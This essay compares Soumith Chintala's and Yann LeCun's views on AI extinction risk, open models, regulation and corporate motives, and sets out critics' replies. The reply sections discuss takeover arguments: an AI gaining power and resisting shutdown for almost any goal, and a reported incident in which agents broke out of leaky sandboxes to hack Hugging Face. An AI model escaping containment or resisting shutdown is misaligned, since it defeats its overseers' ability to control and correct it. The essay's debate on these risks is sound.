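Yann LeCun has publicly made the claims about extinction that people tend to attribute to Chintala. Chintala started out in LeCun's lab at New York University, and the two then spent eleven years at the same company. They agree that AI should be open and that a few companies should not control it. But LeCun also argues that AI will not try to take over, that it cannot become superhuman suddenly, and that engineers will make it safe. Chintala is not known to have made any of these claims.

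### LeCun's case

LeCun has left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs. The Paris company builds world models for industry, which are AI systems meant to predict what will happen in their physical surroundings (Constantin, 2026, *I think he’s completely deluded*). His views on extinction have not softened. He told Forlini in an interview that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In his most recent known remarks on the subject, in Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

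LeCun's best-known argument is that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he called such fears "preposterous" and said that intelligence and the wish to take over are unrelated. He thinks the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that people have it because of evolution. He said orangutans are clever but not social, and have no wish to dominate anyone. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*, he told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted power, Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

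He also thinks safety is a difficult but ordinary engineering problem. Developers would hard-wire a system's objectives so that it could not produce output that broke its guardrails. He told TIME that designing these guardrails is similar to designing laws for people. He compares AI to jet aircraft, which took decades of careful engineering to become safe.

He wrote on Twitter in 2023 that a hard takeoff was "utterly impossible". He thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level intelligence. In a speech during the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where AI can invent things "a little bit" because a computer can check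 the results. In Seoul he argued that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and rule over people.

LeCun would let governments regulate products that reach the public, but not research. He and Andrew Ng argued against the proposed six-month pause in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, and he told the Financial Times that regulating AI at that stage was like regulating jets before anyone had invented them. At the UN, he compared restricting access to AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism".

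### Claim by claim

| Question | Chintala | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open models will lead to better outcomes for society | Open platforms are the only way to give people a wide choice of AI systems |
| Concentrated power | Hard to trust; he has not ranked it against other dangers | A bigger danger than everything else |
| Pace of progress | People will experience the route to AGI as continuous; no date | Gradual; a hard takeoff is impossible; human-level AI is more than two or three years away |
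| Would machines seek control? | No statement found | Only if people designed them to |
| Extinction | No statement found | Not worried "at all" |
| Regulation of AI | No statement found | Regulate products, not research |

Chintala and LeCun hold very similar views on openness. At the UN, LeCun warned that AI assistants would soon supply nearly all the information people see, and that a handful of American and Chinese companies would control them. He said no AI system is unbiased, so people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Chintala's complaint about Californian biases is a narrower version of LeCun's argument.

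LeCun goes further than Chintala on concentrated power. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, published the same month as Chintala's podcast interview, he called it "a much bigger danger than everything else", which implies that he ranks extinction below it. Chintala has made no such ranking.

They also propose different remedies. Chintala wanted to pool users' feedback on open models funded by large companies. LeCun wants countries and institutions to build a model together. In his Project Tapestry, each participant would use its own computers to train on its own cultural material, and would share only the resulting parameters without handing over its data. Unlike Chintala's scheme, this would spread control over how a model is made, but it depends on many governments and companies cooperating for years. Chintala told Latent Space that open source "always has a coordination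 problem", because a single well-funded company finds it easier to organise its work.

Chintala and LeCun agree only partly about AI progress. Chintala said that useful home robots need work but no obvious breakthrough, whereas LeCun cites the lack of domestic robots as evidence that AI needs another revolution. LeCun also concludes from gradual progress that an AI takeover cannot happen, but Chintala did not draw that conclusion.

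### The replies to LeCun

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, argued with LeCun on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun had suggested that society already uses corporate law to control superhuman entities, namely companies. Yudkowsky replied that people's intelligence combines poorly in groups. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann, and noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had once beaten a large team led by four grandmasters.

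The chess example is a little unfair to LeCun, since a chess team can make only one move at a time, while a company can do thousands of things at once. But companies are not a reassuring precedent either. Other critics of LeCun pointed out that the East India Company acquired an army and conquered large territories, and that corporate law improved only after many such failures.

In a separate reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, LeCun wrote that, at worst, nobody would work out how to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. This is the weakest part of his case, because it assumes that developers will recognise the danger in time and that all of them will then decide not to deploy, including those who expect a competitor to go ahead.

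LeCun's own account of recent accidents makes that harder to believe. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable", that the agents' sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right, but the labs he describes are among those that would have to notice a much more dangerous system and decide not to use it.

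LeCun added that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which he meant as reassurance. People who fear a takeover mostly don't expect AI to want status as apes do. They argue that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better with more resources and will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to gain power and resist control, whatever it was built for. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox to finish its task needs no desire to dominate anyone. LeCun's point about orangutans is a good answer to the fear of vengeful robots shown in films, but it doesn't address this argument.

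At the Munk Debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark defended it. LeCun argued, roughly, that there is no such threat because people will solve the problem. One critic of the debate compared this to saying that fires do not threaten cities. Fires seldom destroy whole cities now because cities have fire brigades and building codes, and someone who wants to pay for the brigade can agree that cities seldom burn. LeCun seems to think that normal engineering will be enough without a special effort, so his case depends on whether his design for safe AI would work.

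The same critic thought it would not, because LeCun's design requires someone to write an objective that makes a human-level system serve people, and LeCun had not shown how to do that. If the objective is slightly wrong, the system may pursue it even when that harms people. LeCun's comparison with laws has a similar problem, because people and companies look for loopholes, and laws work largely because a state can overpower whoever breaks them. LeCun also argued that good people would use powerful AI to stop bad people's AI, but that fails if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that reliably does what good people want.

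TIME corrected the comparison with jets in an editor's note to the interview, which said that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry could learn from those crashes because there were always more flights and more engineers, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

LeCun has a stronger case when he says that today's systems have serious limits, but he has had to revise his account of what those limits are. In 2023 he said that AI models were "not capable of real reasoning". By 2026 he made an exception for coding and mathematics, though his phrase "a little bit" understates what AI had invented in mathematics by the end of that year. The exception matters because AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics. An AI that was bad at housework could still speed up the development of its successors,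 which is the route to danger that Bengio describes. LeCun replies that self-improvement hardly works outside fields where a computer can check the answer. That might slow the process a lot, but many steps in AI research have results a computer can measure.

Few of these replies apply to Chintala, because he has not compared AI to companies under corporate law, said that machines lack the will to dominate, or promised that developers would stop in time. The criticism of LeCun's design partly applies to him, because his call for feedback from all humans does not solve the same problem either.

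Another criticism of the Munk Debate is that all four debaters kept shifting from the question of whether AI is an existential threat to which policies would be good or bad. LeCun did this again at the UN, where he argued that restricting access to AI would endanger democracy. That may be true, but it does not make the technology any safer. Chintala's arguments for open models are also about policy, so anyone who quotes them as evidence that extinction is unlikely makes the same mistake.

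### Who gains from openness

Critics of both men can point to their employers. Chintala himself explained why openness benefited Meta, which needed better AI for its products regardless of who owned the advances. He told Latent Space that Meta paid for PyTorch because owning the standard tool gave it "a timeline edge", and that Meta sells neither hardware nor cloud computing. It could therefore give AI away without undercutting its main business. At the Lightspeed event he said that releasing Llama would help researchers understand the models and find their limits, and help others build new products with them.

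LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". According to the journalist Cade Metz, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also brought LeCun along for support when he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg was worried about what lawmakers might think.

Still, LeCun has kept the same views since leaving Meta, and he says he tried and failed to get its leaders to play a large part in his plan for a shared global model. He is therefore unlikely to have been simply repeating the company's line. He now has a new commercial interest, because AMI Labs is built on the expectation that language models will not be enough. Chintala's employer, Thinking Machines Lab, also has a commercial interest, since it gives away Inkling's weights and offers customers a platform, Tinker, for fine-tuning the model.

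Developers of closed models have interests too, since rules restricting open models would remove cheap competitors. LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that people calling for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would protect established companies. Fortune reported that opponents of SB 1047 said it could concentrate AI in a few rich companies. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called it a "light touch, basic safety bill".

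The companies' behaviour doesn't fit this theory very well. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 alongside Meta, and both signed the 2026 letter against restricting open weights. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Since the company grew, he has at times played down the danger, when a cynic would have expected him to emphasise it.

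LeCun's accusation has also changed. In 2026 he told Forlini that warnings from Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and he called Amodei "deluded". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a commercial trick, because a deluded person believes what he says. LeCun also blamed the fears on "paranoia" among effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Like Chintala's view that the belief comes from upbringing, this explanation doesn't establish whether the belief is true.

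Someone's motive is a reason to check their argument more carefully, but it cannot settle the dispute over open models. Understanding AI described the disagreement over SB 1047 more usefully. Dan Hendrycks, whose group co-sponsored the bill, thought there was an 80% chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years. Regardless of who stood to gain, strict rules on large models made sense if he was right, and the bill was excessive if large models pose no such risk.

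Neither Chintala's colleagues nor his employers are a good guide to his views. The founding team at Thinking Machines Lab included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left for Anthropic to work on alignment, and Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Chintala joined the company later and has not said whether he shares their concerns.
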